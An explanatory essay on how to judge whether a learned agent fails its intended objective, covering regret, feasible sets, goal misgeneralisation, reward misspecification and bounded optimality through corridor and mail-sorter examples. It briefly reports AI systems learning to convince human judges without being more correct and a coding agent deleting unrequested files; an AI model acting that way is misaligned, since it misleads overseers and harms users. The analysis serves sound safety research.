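# What it means to claim that a learned agent fails its intended objective

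## What does a claim that an agent fails its objective say?

A learned agent is a computer program that takes actions in an environment and whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include programs trained to play video games and language models that write and run code. Much of the vocabulary for describing learned agents comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, a reward signal scores the result, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

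The agent this process produces sometimes does things its designers did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls it an accident when a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system deployed for that task produced harmful and unexpected results. People more often say that the agent failed its objective. They are comparing what the agent did with something better it could have done, and they usually also guess at the cause.

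### Policies, rewards and regret

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. It can step left, step right or stay put, and a run ends when the agent reaches either end or time runs out. The designers want the agent to pick up a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right end. In the test, it is equally likely to be at either end. This is a simplified version of CoinRun, the video game that Langosco, Koch and colleagues used to produce one of the best-known failures of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

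A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation. "Always right" is a policy, and so is "go to the coin", which steps towards whichever end has the coin. These two policies produce the same movements in training, where the coin is always on the right. They are still different policies, because a policy also covers situations that did not occur in training.

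The *training reward* is the signal the agent trains on. In the corridor, it might be a line of code that returns 1 when the agent touches the coin and 0 otherwise. The *intended objective* is what the designers want the agent to achieve, written as a score U for each policy. Here U is the chance that the policy picks up the coin in the test.

The reward an agent is trained on can differ from the intended objective. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents several small test environments with such a difference. In one of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 point for every step, and a box stands in the way. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box into a position it cannot move it back from, while the longer route leaves the box movable. A second score, hidden from the agent, represents U. It subtracts a further 5 points if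 the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. An agent that maximises the visible reward takes the shorter route and loses points on the hidden score.

Chance enters most tasks, so a policy's score is an average, or *expected score*. For "always right" in the test, the coin lies on the right half the time and on the left half the time:

U(always right) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

In longer tasks, rewards arrive at many moments. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the standard way to combine them, which is to multiply each reward by a discount factor (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step that has passed, add up the results over a run, and average the totals over everything that chance decides. The corridor needs no discounting, because only one event in it counts.

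*Regret* is the best score in the feasible set minus the score that the agent obtained, where the *feasible set* is the set of policies counted as achievable by the agent. In symbols, with F for the feasible set and π for a policy:

regret(π) = (the largest U(π′) for any π′ in F) − U(π)

If F holds the four simplest policies for the corridor, the figures come out as follows.

| Policy | Chance of the coin in training | U (chance of the coin in the test) | Regret in the test |
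|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always right | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The trained agent always goes right. Its regret by this calculation is 0.5, but only if "go to the coin" is in F.

### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who watches the test and says that the agent fails its objective is making three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

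One claim is that the designers' objective was the coin. The agent's movements cannot establish this, because the same movements would score a perfect 1.0 if the designers had wanted a courier that walks to the right-hand door and had included the coin only as decoration. Evidence for the claim has to come from what people wrote down, asked for or complained about, and there is often little of it. Leike and colleagues could write their hidden score as code because they had designed the toy world around it. In real applications, they note, such a score exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wishes to see, and neither the agent nor the designer has access to it.

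The next claim is that the agent could have done better, meaning that some policy in the feasible set has a U above 0.5, or equivalently that the agent's regret is greater than zero. This claim is counterfactual, and a recording of the test shows only the policy that the agent followed. In the table, one policy has a U above 0.5, and an agent can follow that policy only if it can tell where the coin is.

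A claim that an agent fails its objective also includes a claim about the cause. Two engineers may agree that the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and that it could have done so, but disagree about whether the reward code or the choice of training levels caused the failure. A third may agree about the objective but deny that this agent could have done any better.

### Three diagnoses and what each would change

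Researchers usually choose among three diagnoses.

*Reward misspecification* means that the training reward ranks achievable policies differently from the intended objective, so an agent can get more reward by doing worse on the objective. To fix this, the developer has to change the reward, either by rewriting the code that computes it or, if human judges supply it, by changing what the judges see and how they decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the term "goal misspecification", describes a case with human judges in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing the judges that the answers were correct, but did not make more of the answers correct.

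*Goal misgeneralisation* means that the training reward was right, but in new situations the agent competently pursues a different goal that earned just as much reward during training. To fix this, the developer keeps the reward and changes the situations in which the agent trains. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) put more varied training data first among their remedies, but admit that developers will struggle to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter.

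A *capability failure* means the agent falls short because it cannot do better, whatever it aims at. The developer has to supply what is missing, such as a sharper camera, more memory, a larger network or longer training.

The distinction between the last two is fairly recent. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the process went wrong. The designer might have written down the wrong formal objective, known the right one but found it impractical to check often, or written down the right one but trained on poor data or with a model that was not expressive enough. The last group includes both training data that leave the goal ambiguous because the coin never moves, and a model that lacks an ability because it is too weak to pick out the coin. These two cases now have different names, and Langosco and colleagues trace their explicit separation to work from 2019.

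Misdiagnosing why an agent fails can lead to a fix that makes its behaviour worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned parts. One predicts the outcomes of each action, and the other scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions help if the agent blunders because its predictions are poor. But if the scoring part is biased towards the wrong outcomes, better predictions let the agent plan more competently towards them, and its behaviour gets worse.

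The corridor shows milder versions of the same mistake. Suppose the developer starts varying which end the coin is at during training, but the agent cannot see the coin. Its test score stays at 0.5, because without seeing the coin it picks the correct end at most half the time. Or suppose the developer gives the agent a better camera but leaves the coin at the right end throughout training. "Always right" still earns every reward, so using the camera would earn the agent nothing extra.

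### How much a diagnosis assumes about ability

Calling a failure goal misgeneralisation seems to say something about what the agent could have done. The published definitions disagree about whether it does.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, makes ability an explicit condition of misalignment. Under its definition, a model that produces B where the user would prefer A is misaligned if it can produce A and can tell when the user wants A rather than B. In the corridor, the agent must therefore be able to walk left and to tell that the coin is on the left. Shah and colleagues build on the same notion of capability. They speak of goal misgeneralisation only where the agent's abilities in the test include those that the intended goal requires and its behaviour fits some other goal. An agent without those abilities has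 suffered a capability failure.

Langosco and colleagues set a weaker requirement. Under their formal definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the test and its movements look more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of an unoptimised mechanism. The agent need not have been able to reach the coin. Their introduction describes an agent that "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere" and competently walks to the wrong place, and they call this goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues would call the same walk to the right a capability failure if the agent could not have recognised the coin. So a claim that an agent misgeneralises its goal implies that it could have done better under Shah and colleagues' definition, but not under Langosco and colleagues'.

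### Why the agent goes right

At least three explanations fit the agent in the corridor.

The agent may want to reach the right-hand end of the level, in the sense that it steers towards that end across the situations it meets. This doesn't require it to have desires. On this account, the agent can see the coin and could walk left to fetch it. The code correctly gave reward for reaching the coin, but "go to the coin" and "always go right" earned the same reward in training, and training happened to produce the second.

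The agent may be unable to see the coin, perhaps because the camera is too coarse or because the network never learned to distinguish the coin from the background. In that case, the agent could not have followed the policy "go to the coin", and always moving right is as good as any other policy available to it.

Alternatively, training may have rewarded the agent for the wrong thing. Suppose that the reward code gave a reward for touching the right-hand wall. Since the coin always lay against that wall, the log of rewards would be the same as if the code had been correct. The two versions would differ in a run with the coin on the left, but training included no such run. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo applies the original reward to competent but unwanted behaviour in the test. A high reward indicates misspecification, and a low one indicates goal misgeneralisation. In the corridor,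 a developer can check this by reading one line of code. Ngo warns that the check works less well when the test differs greatly from training, because there may then be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to the new setting.

Even in the corridor, reading the reward code is not enough to explain the agent's failure. If the reward is correct, the agent may be trying to reach the right-hand end or may be unable to see the coin, and even an incorrect reward would not show that the agent can see it. No number of runs of the same test can distinguish the three explanations, because they all predict that the agent goes right every time and picks up the coin about half the time.

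Deployed systems raise the same difficulty with more at stake. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real incidents of AI systems working against their users, considers a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have been pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may equally have misread the instructions or lost track of them. The paper gives a lower score to any incident for which a mundane explanation is at least as plausible, and it instructs its classifier to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. These rules are a reasonable way to avoid inflating the count, but they use an assumption in place of missing evidence about the agent's abilities.

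Judgements about whether the agent could have done better can be circular. An observer who already believes that the agent is trying to reach the right-hand end of the level will say that it ignored the coin, which implies that it could see the coin. Another who already believes that the agent cannot see the coin will say that it did as well as it could. Both infer the agent's abilities from an assumed cause of its behaviour, and the behaviour is consistent with either assumption. Can anyone show that the agent could have done better without first assuming why it did not?

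## How is the set of achievable behaviours defined?

The corridor agent had a regret of 0.5 because its feasible set, the policies it could have followed, included "go to the coin". The calculation did not show that this policy belonged in the set. Defining a feasible set requires describing the agent's limits, starting with the machine it runs on, and working out which policies remain.

### Functions, programs and machines

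Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), give a definition precise enough to prove theorems about. It separates an agent's behaviour from the code that produces it. An *agent function* f takes everything the agent has perceived up to some moment and returns its action at that moment, so it is a deterministic policy in which "the situation" means the whole history of perceptions.

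An *agent program* l is a piece of code that runs on a machine M, one time step after another. In each step the program takes in a new perception, updates its internal state and puts out an action, which may be "do nothing" if the computation is still going. Running l on M yields exactly one agent function, written Agent(l, M). Many agent functions have no program that produces them on a given machine. Those that do have one form the set

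Feasible(M) = all f such that f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run

Timing makes this set much smaller than the set of computable functions. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, and feasible only if a program on M returns it at the right moment. A program that needs an hour to recognise the coin computes the correct direction, but only after the run in the corridor has ended.

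The score U comes from the designer, and the program need not contain any representation of it. If the designer expects several environments, U(f) is the average over them, weighted by their probabilities. Two standards of good behaviour follow:

perfect rationality: the f with the largest U(f) among all agent functions

bounded optimality: the l with the largest U(Agent(l, M)) among all programs that M can run

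Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with a personal computer that plays tournament chess against grandmasters. A perfectly rational function would earn the most expected points, but they claim that no program can play this way. A program could find the ideal move by searching every line of play to the end, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. A bounded-optimal program must exist, because a computer with 8 megabytes (2^26 bits) of memory can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs. Some program in this finite set must have the best expected result, though nobody knows which. So at least one chess program has zero regret against Feasible(M), even though every one has positive regret against all agent functions if their claim is right.

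The comparison is between whole programs rather than between the computations available at each move, because choosing the best computation itself takes computation. Russell and Subramanian point out that this choice is often harder than the original problem. Designers control the program, which has to serve in every position. A single blunder therefore doesn't show that a program is suboptimal, since using the memory or time needed to prevent it might have lost more points in other games.

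### Which network should a mail sorter run?

Their worked example is a machine that sorts letters. A camera scans the handwritten postcode on each letter, and the machine has to send the letter to a bin by the time the next one arrives. The machine has several neural networks for reading postcodes, each with a known run time and chance of being right. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine sorts the current one using the answer from the most accurate network that has finished, or rejects it if none has.

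In a hypothetical example, a fast network takes 1 second and is right half the time, while a slow network takes 4 seconds and is right 80% of the time. A correctly sorted letter scores 1 and any other letter scores 0.

Suppose the next letter always arrives after exactly 4 seconds. The best program runs the slow network alone and scores 0.8. Running the fast network first would take a second, so the slow one would not finish until second 5 and the score would drop to 0.5. Russell and Subramanian prove that, with a known deadline, running the most accurate single network that can finish in time is always an optimal program.

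Now suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds.

| Program | Calculation | U |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Slow network only | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Fast network, then slow network | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.60 |

In the sequence, the fast network finishes at second 1 and the slow one at second 5. There is a 40% chance that the next letter arrives between those times, in which case the machine can use the fast network's answer. If it ran only the slow network, it would have no answer if the next letter arrived in the first 4 seconds.

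A sequence of networks doesn't always beat a single network. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, three networks take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, with a 10-second window. Running all three in order scores 0.25, the same as running the 5-second network alone. The gain is clearer in their simulation, which had 40 networks to choose from and letters that arrived at random. Sorting worked best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew when they made the arrival times more variable.

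The real postcode reader that inspired the example used a single network on a chip. If only single networks count as programs, the best of them has zero regret. The same network has positive regret if sequences of networks also count, although the hardware and the letters are unchanged. Feasible(M) therefore depends on the language in which M accepts programs, as well as on M's speed and memory.

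Small differences in hardware can also change which program is best. To allow for this, Russell and Subramanian define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. In its simplest version, a program meets the standard if there is some factor k such that, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well as every other program does on the original machine. They built one mail-sorting program without tailoring it to any arrival pattern. On a machine four times as fast, it beat the programs tailored to each pattern across the whole range they tested. The looser standard helps with diagnosis because it distinguishes programs that need only a moderately faster machine from those that no speed-up would fix. However, it is informative only when k is modest, and the definition sets no upper limit on k.

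### Fixed limits and graded costs

Feasible(M) either admits a behaviour or excludes it. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, gives a more general formulation that can also charge for resources by degree. For a program π in a class Π of candidate programs,

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

where U is how well the program does the task and C is the cost of the resources it uses in doing so. Icard describes two ways to set limits with this equation. His "panoramic" approach puts into Π only programs that the theorist considers broadly feasible, and ignores any differences in cost among them, so that V equals U. His "cost-theoretic" approach estimates a cost for each program and subtracts it.

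In the mail sorter example, a deadline of 3 seconds removes the slow network from Π and leaves the fast one as the best available. A penalty of c per second keeps both networks in Π but lowers the fast one's value to 0.5 − c and the slow one's to 0.8 − 4c, so the slow network is better as long as c is below 0.1. Russell and Subramanian also analyse the penalty case, and find that the single network with the highest quality after subtracting the time penalty is optimal.

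The right approach depends on what else the agent could do with the resource. Icard treats the cost of a resource as the value of the best alternative use that the agent gives up. If a theorist can list every relevant use, Π already includes those alternatives and a separate cost is redundant. But almost everything an agent does takes time and energy, so nobody can list all their uses. The theorist then measures a proxy, such as seconds, and converts it to value at some rate. Icard notes that using the same rate for all programs in Π severely limits how freely a theorist can invent costs to fit a behaviour.

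Graded costs leave it ambiguous whether a machine has failed. At c = 0.15, the fast network has a V of 0.35 and the slow one 0.2, so a machine that runs the fast network achieves the highest V it can. But it misreads half the letters when it could have misread a fifth, so its regret in terms of U is 0.3. The cost of time may explain that shortfall, but a post office that doesn't care how long the machine takes is still left with the extra misread letters. Subtracting C from the standard makes sense only if the designers bear the cost or have agreed to count it.

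Both formulations derive from the work of the economist Herbert Simon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that in 1955 Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational decision-maker of economics with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. Icard quotes his suggestion that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". On this view, an agent's poor eyesight is a fixed part of the problem, like the walls of the corridor. Icard therefore makes every verdict depend on assumptions about which outcomes are good for the agent and what limits it works under.

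### Nested sets for a learned agent

A designer of the mail sorter can pick any program on the list. Nobody picks the weights of a neural network (the numbers inside it that determine its output) in that way, because a training algorithm sets them. This creates several places to draw the line around what a learned agent could have done. From the widest set to the narrowest, they are:

- *possible* policies, which the laws of physics and the agent's body allow, whatever does the computing and sensing;
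- *representable* policies, which an agent with this architecture and these sensors would follow under some setting of its weights;
- *trainable* policies, which the training method can arrive at from the available data, given different random starting points;
- *inducible* policies, which the finished weights follow when someone adds a fixed input, such as an instruction at the start of every task;
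- the *actual* policy, which the agent followed.

Each set contains the next, provided that the representable and trainable sets also include the behaviours that each network produces with any added fixed input.

The added input has to be the same in every run. Suppose the corridor agent has learned to follow arrows on the wall. If an experimenter points the arrow at the coin before each run, the agent will get a perfect score, but only because the experimenter has found the coin for it. If the arrow always points left, the agent will score 0.5.

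Shrinking the feasible set never increases an agent's regret, because the best policy in a subset cannot beat the best policy in the full set. In the corridor, no policy scores higher than "go to the coin", so the agent's regret against all policies is the 0.5 already calculated.

Now let F contain only policies that cannot see the coin. Such a policy ends at the right-hand end with some probability p and at the left-hand end with some probability q. These probabilities are the same wherever the coin is, since the coin has no influence on the agent's movements. A run ends at most once, so p + q is at most 1, and

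U = ½ × p + ½ × q ≤ 0.5

"Always right" reaches this maximum. Its regret against the policies that cannot see the coin is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

"Cannot see the coin" also needs an exact meaning. Suppose the corridor has nine cells, the agent starts in the fifth, and its camera shows only the neighbouring cells. It cannot see either end from the start, but it can walk three steps right, look at the last cell, and turn round if the coin isn't there. Walking from there to the left end takes seven more steps. With a limit of ten steps this policy scores 1.0, and with a limit of nine no policy does better than 0.5. The policy also requires the agent to remember that it has looked. Otherwise it would turn right again after one step back, and would move between the same two cells until time ran out. Whether the short-sighted agent has any regret therefore depends on its memory and time limit as well as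 its camera.

For an agent that always goes right, the following table gives the highest U in each set under four different assumptions about it.

| Assumption about the agent | Possible | Representable | Trainable | Inducible | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera never shows the coin | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Some weights would seek the coin, but this training never produces them | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
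| Another run of the same training would have produced a coin-seeker, but these weights ignore the coin under any added input | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| These weights seek the coin if every run shows a coin symbol in the corner of the screen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In every row, the agent walks right, scores 0.5 and has a regret of 0.5 against the possible policies. The rows differ in where the best score drops from 1.0 to 0.5. In other cases, the best score could drop a little at several steps, and the drops would add up to the total regret.

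### How learning theory divides the same shortfall

Statistical learning theory has a similar way of adding up shortfalls. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), consider a program that learns to predict outputs from examples. Its expected error exceeds that of the best possible prediction rule by an amount that they split exactly into three parts:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

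*Approximation error* is the gap between the best possible rule and the best rule in the family available to the learner, such as all the settings of a network's weights. *Estimation error* arises because the rule that does best on a finite set of examples may not do best on new cases. *Optimisation error* is the further change that comes from stopping the search before it finds the best rule for those examples. Approximation error corresponds roughly to the drop from possible to representable policies. Estimation and optimisation error together make up the gap between the best representable policy and the one training produced. None of the three concerns inducible policies, because this analysis treats the finished network as a single rule and doesn't cover what it would do with an added input.

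Reducing one part of the error can increase another. A larger family of rules lowers approximation error but, for the same number of examples, typically raises estimation error. A less exact search raises optimisation error but leaves time to process more examples, which lowers estimation error. When computing time is the limit, this can reduce the total error. Among the algorithms Bottou and Bousquet analyse, those worst at optimisation give the best results on new cases. So a developer who blames the architecture and enlarges the network might, in theory, make the agent worse.

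According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), practical networks can have so many adjustable numbers that the classical trade-off suggests they shouldn't be able to learn. The trade-off doesn't prove this, and they do learn. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), reviews the newer theory, which often replaces the exact sum with an upper bound. Many of the analyses it covers assume that training finds the best rule for the examples, which sets optimisation error to zero. Its complete guarantees cover all three errors, but they apply to a specially structured network and a particular training algorithm. For most networks in use, theory therefore gives no sharp boundary for the trainable set, and developers find out what training can reach largely by trying it.

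Reinforcement learning theory also compares a learner with the best member of a class. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, the learner succeeds if it very probably returns a policy that scores within a small margin ε of the best policy in a given class Π. The class is "realizable" if it contains the optimal policy, and the setting is "agnostic" if nobody assumes that it does. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) uses the same goal and proves limits on how much data three algorithms need, given some assumptions about the shape of Π. If Π holds only policies that cannot see the coin, a learner that returns "always right" fully meets this goal.

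The thesis also includes a classical result that separates representable from trainable policies. For some classes, the number of samples a learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of possible action sequences, policies in Π, or situation-action pairs, whichever is smallest. With three actions and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion action sequences. If the other two numbers are as large, the class may contain a good policy that the developer could not collect enough data to find.

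Russell and Subramanian apply the comparison to the mail sorter when both the networks and the estimates of their quality come from sample letters. Suppose each learned network is within ε of the best network with the same run time, and each quality estimate is within δ of the truth. The learned program then falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2δ. The δ counts twice because the estimates can underrate a good sequence and overrate the one selected. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. Even with perfect networks, wrong estimates can lead to a poor choice of which to run.

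The division into three errors misses the corridor failure for two reasons. First, Bottou and Bousquet's "best possible rule" is the best use of the inputs the learner gets. If the camera never shows the coin, that rule also scores 0.5, so the excess error is zero. Second, their analysis assumes that training examples and new cases come from the same source. In training, "always right" scores a perfect 1.0, so all three errors are zero by that measure. A million more levels with the coin on the right would not reveal the shortfall of 0.5, which appears only when someone moves the coin.

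### In what sense could the agent have done otherwise?

Once the weights, the machine and the surrounding code are fixed, the agent is a fixed program l on a machine M, and Agent(l, M) is a single function. The same history of perceptions always leads to the same action, unless the program draws random numbers. In that case the action may vary, but the probabilities stay the same, and so do the policy and its U. Under this description, the agent could not have followed any other policy.

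Whether an agent could have behaved differently depends on what is allowed to vary. A pocket calculator in degrees mode cannot return 0 for the sine of π, but it can if pressing the mode key is allowed. These statements don't conflict because they hold different things fixed. For a learned agent, the representable set contains the behaviours achievable by varying the weights, the trainable set contains those achievable by varying the training run, and the inducible set contains those achievable by varying only the added input. The claim "It could have reached the coin" is incomplete until the speaker specifies which of these sets is meant.

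The choice of set should depend on what the speaker wants to blame. A speaker who blames the architecture has to show that no setting of the weights gives a good policy, even though the sensors supply the information the task needs. If a good policy is representable but training did not produce it, the fault is in the training, and the trainable set helps to locate it. If other runs of the same training produce an agent that seeks the coin, the data did not determine the outcome. If none do, the developer has to change the data or the method.

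Blaming a failure on the trained agent's aims requires using the inducible set, because it only makes sense to ask why the finished weights ordinarily produce something else if they can produce the better behaviour. Shah and colleagues include this kind of ability in their definition of goal misgeneralisation, which would exclude the agents in the first three rows of the table above. The inducible set is hard to measure, since failing to find an input that produces a behaviour doesn't prove that there is none.

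Narrowing the set of achievable behaviours does not make the intended objective less demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about arithmetic, where the standard of correctness is the same for children and adults although a good curriculum differs between them. In the corridor, the designers want the agent to get the coin whether or not it can see it. If the agent has zero regret relative to policies that cannot see the coin, that is a reason to fit a better camera rather than accept half the coins. Every agent has zero regret relative to a set that contains only its actual policy, so anyone who may choose the set after watching the agent can always pick one under which it has not failed.

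## Why can adding constraints make any behaviour optimal?

If we choose the feasible set after observing an agent, we can make its regret zero for any policy π and any objective U. *Rationalising* a behaviour means describing the objective, the constraints and the costs so that the behaviour is optimal, and there are several ways to do this.

### Three proofs

The shortest proof uses the feasible set F = {π}, which contains only the agent's own policy. The best score in F is U(π), so the regret is U(π) − U(π) = 0.

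A set with one member looks suspicious, but a much larger set gives the same result. Let F contain every policy that scores no higher than π:

F = all π′ such that U(π′) ≤ U(π)

This set includes π, and no policy in it scores higher than π, so the regret is again zero. It is also the largest set that gives π zero regret, because every policy outside it scores higher than π.

The remaining proof keeps every policy and charges for the better ones. Give each policy π′ the cost

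C(π′) = max(0, U(π′) − U(π))

and judge policies by V = U − C. A policy that scores no higher than π pays nothing. A policy that scores higher pays exactly the difference, which brings it down to U(π). So V(π′) is never more than U(π), and since π pays nothing, V(π) = U(π). No policy has a higher V than π.

The table shows the effect of these costs in the corridor when the coin is equally likely to be at either end. Always going right is optimal under one set of costs, and never moving is optimal under the other.

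| Policy | U | Cost to excuse "always right" | Resulting V | Cost to excuse "stay" | Resulting V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Icard writes that any behaviour is optimal under some analysis. He calls this the risk of triviality, and considers it the most formidable challenge to any method that explains behaviour as optimal.

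Nobody publishes an analysis that includes the cost max(0, U(π′) − U(π)), but researchers can get the same result by revising their assumptions. In *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (2026), the philosopher Brendan Fleig-Goldstein describes how this happens in "rational analysis", a method that the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1990. The researcher describes a goal and an environment, works out the optimal behaviour, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher tries revising the descriptions until they do.

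### Changing the objective instead

Changing the objective can rationalise a behaviour just as easily. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention the simplest case, a reward that is always zero, under which every policy is optimal. A more selective reward gives 1 point whenever the agent does what a given policy π would do and 0 otherwise. If π is deterministic, it collects every available point, and a policy that departs from it along the way collects fewer.

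Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, conclude that "optimal" is never an absolute statement, because someone can engineer an objective that makes any given policy optimal. They still think that describing an agent by its objective explains more than listing its actions, since an objective also ranks the alternatives the agent passed over. This is true when the objective comes from somewhere other than the policy, such as a designer's instructions, but a reward copied from π adds nothing to the list of actions.

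Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, concludes that no evidence could refute the claim that people maximise some unobserved utility. He discusses experiments in which people choose between a certain $10 and a 2% chance of $1,000. The gamble is worth $20 on average, yet some people take the $10. An economist can say that these people dislike risk and are therefore still maximising their utility. Even if someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the economist can say that the two Zs differed slightly, perhaps because the person made the choices at different times. Hodgson denies that the claim is a tautology, though, because people might not in fact be maximising anything.

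The result about constraints is a tautology because the set {π} always exists and π is always the best policy in it. But it could be false that {π}, or any other set, correctly describes what the agent was able to do.

Changing the objective and adding constraints also affect the designers' complaint differently. An agent that is optimal for a reward for going right still picks up only half the coins, and the designers can still complain that it pursued something they did not want. Adding constraints keeps the designers' objective but removes the better policies from the comparison, so their complaint about the agent's behaviour becomes a request for a more capable agent.

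### Exchanging constraints for penalties

A penalty can always replace a constraint. Scores in the corridor lie between 0 and 1, so subtracting 2 from the score of every policy outside F ensures that none of them can outscore a policy inside it.

A constraint can also replace a penalty. Suppose π maximises V = U − C, where C is the penalty. Then π also maximises U among the policies whose penalty is at most C(π), because any of them with a higher U would also have a higher V. A theorist can therefore drop the penalty from the objective and instead limit C to at most C(π).

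These exchanges are less reliable when the penalty for using a resource has to be a fixed amount per unit. Take the mail sorter's fast network (1 second, 50% correct) and slow network (4 seconds, 80% correct), and add a medium one that takes 3 seconds and reads 60% of postcodes correctly. The medium network is the best choice under a 3-second deadline, but no fixed penalty per second makes it the best. If the penalty is c per second, the medium network beats the fast one only if 0.6 − 3c is more than 0.5 − c, so c must be below 0.05. It beats the slow one only if 0.6 − 3c is more than 0.8 − 4c, so c must be above 0.2.

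Penalties also make it harder to distinguish what an agent can do from what it aims at. U − C itself scores policies, so a theorist can present it as the agent's objective. A penalty of 0.5 on "go to the coin" has the same effect on the score whether it represents the effort of looking for the coin or an aversion to coins.

Hard constraints are ambiguous in a similar way. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, the legal speed limit may be 100 km/h and the engine's maximum acceleration may be 4 m/s². Their method treats both limits as constraints and deletes the options that exceed them from the model. A driver can break the speed limit but can't exceed the engine's maximum acceleration, and a list of deleted options doesn't record which kind of limit ruled each one out.

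### Adding plausible limits one at a time

Few people would accept {π} as a serious account of what an agent could do. They would more easily accept a series of ordinary limits that each sound reasonable, even if those limits together leave only π.

In a modified corridor test, the coin is at the left end 70% of the time, though in training it was still always at the right end. "Always right" scores 0.3 and "go to the coin" scores 1.0, so an agent that always goes right has a regret of 0.7 against all policies.

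Someone might suggest that the agent cannot see the coin. If p and q are again a blind policy's chances of ending at the right and at the left, its score is

U = 0.3 × p + 0.7 × q ≤ 0.7

because p + q is at most 1. "Always left" reaches the maximum of 0.7. With the coin equally likely to be at either end, blindness accounted for the agent's whole regret. Here it accounts for 0.3 of the 0.7 and leaves a regret of 0.4, because even a blind agent would have done better to go left.

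But the agent's weights did not change after training, and if it also carries no memory from one run to the next, it had no way to learn that the coin had moved. In training, a blind policy earned reward only by ending at the right, so the policies that made the best use of the training data all have p = 1. If the feasible set contains only those policies, its best score is 0.3 and the agent's regret is 0.

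| Limits on the agent | Best score available | Regret of "always right" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| It cannot see the coin | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| It cannot see the coin or learn of the change after training | 0.3 | 0 |

Both limits are realistic. Together they remove every policy that could have ended at the left, including "always left", even though the agent can physically walk there. If the agent had stood still, it would have scored 0, which would not have been optimal under these two limits. Adding a third limit, such as that training stopped before the agent learned to walk, would have made standing still optimal.

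In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) counts any psychological factor as a constraint if it impairs performance on a given task in a given environment. It follows that all agents do their best relative to their constraints. He calls this assumption unfalsifiable and regards that as an advantage, because a researcher who adopts it can be wrong only about what the constraints are. The researcher then asks which constraints an agent is optimal relative to, instead of whether it is rational.

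Fleig-Goldstein illustrates the idea with a list of constraints on how people draw inferences from evidence. People cannot perceive everything, so they have to infer. Their memory is finite, so they approximate. Their approximations rely on mental samples, which use energy, so they take a limited number. The last constraint is that they take fewer samples than their available energy allows, which is hard to distinguish from the mistake it is supposed to explain. Fleig-Goldstein does say that a deficit in behaviour must not itself count as the constraint, since that would make the account empty. The constraint has to be the conditions under which the deficit occurs, such as the list length beyond which a person's recall fails. By that rule, "takes too few samples" is acceptable only if someone can specify when it happens.

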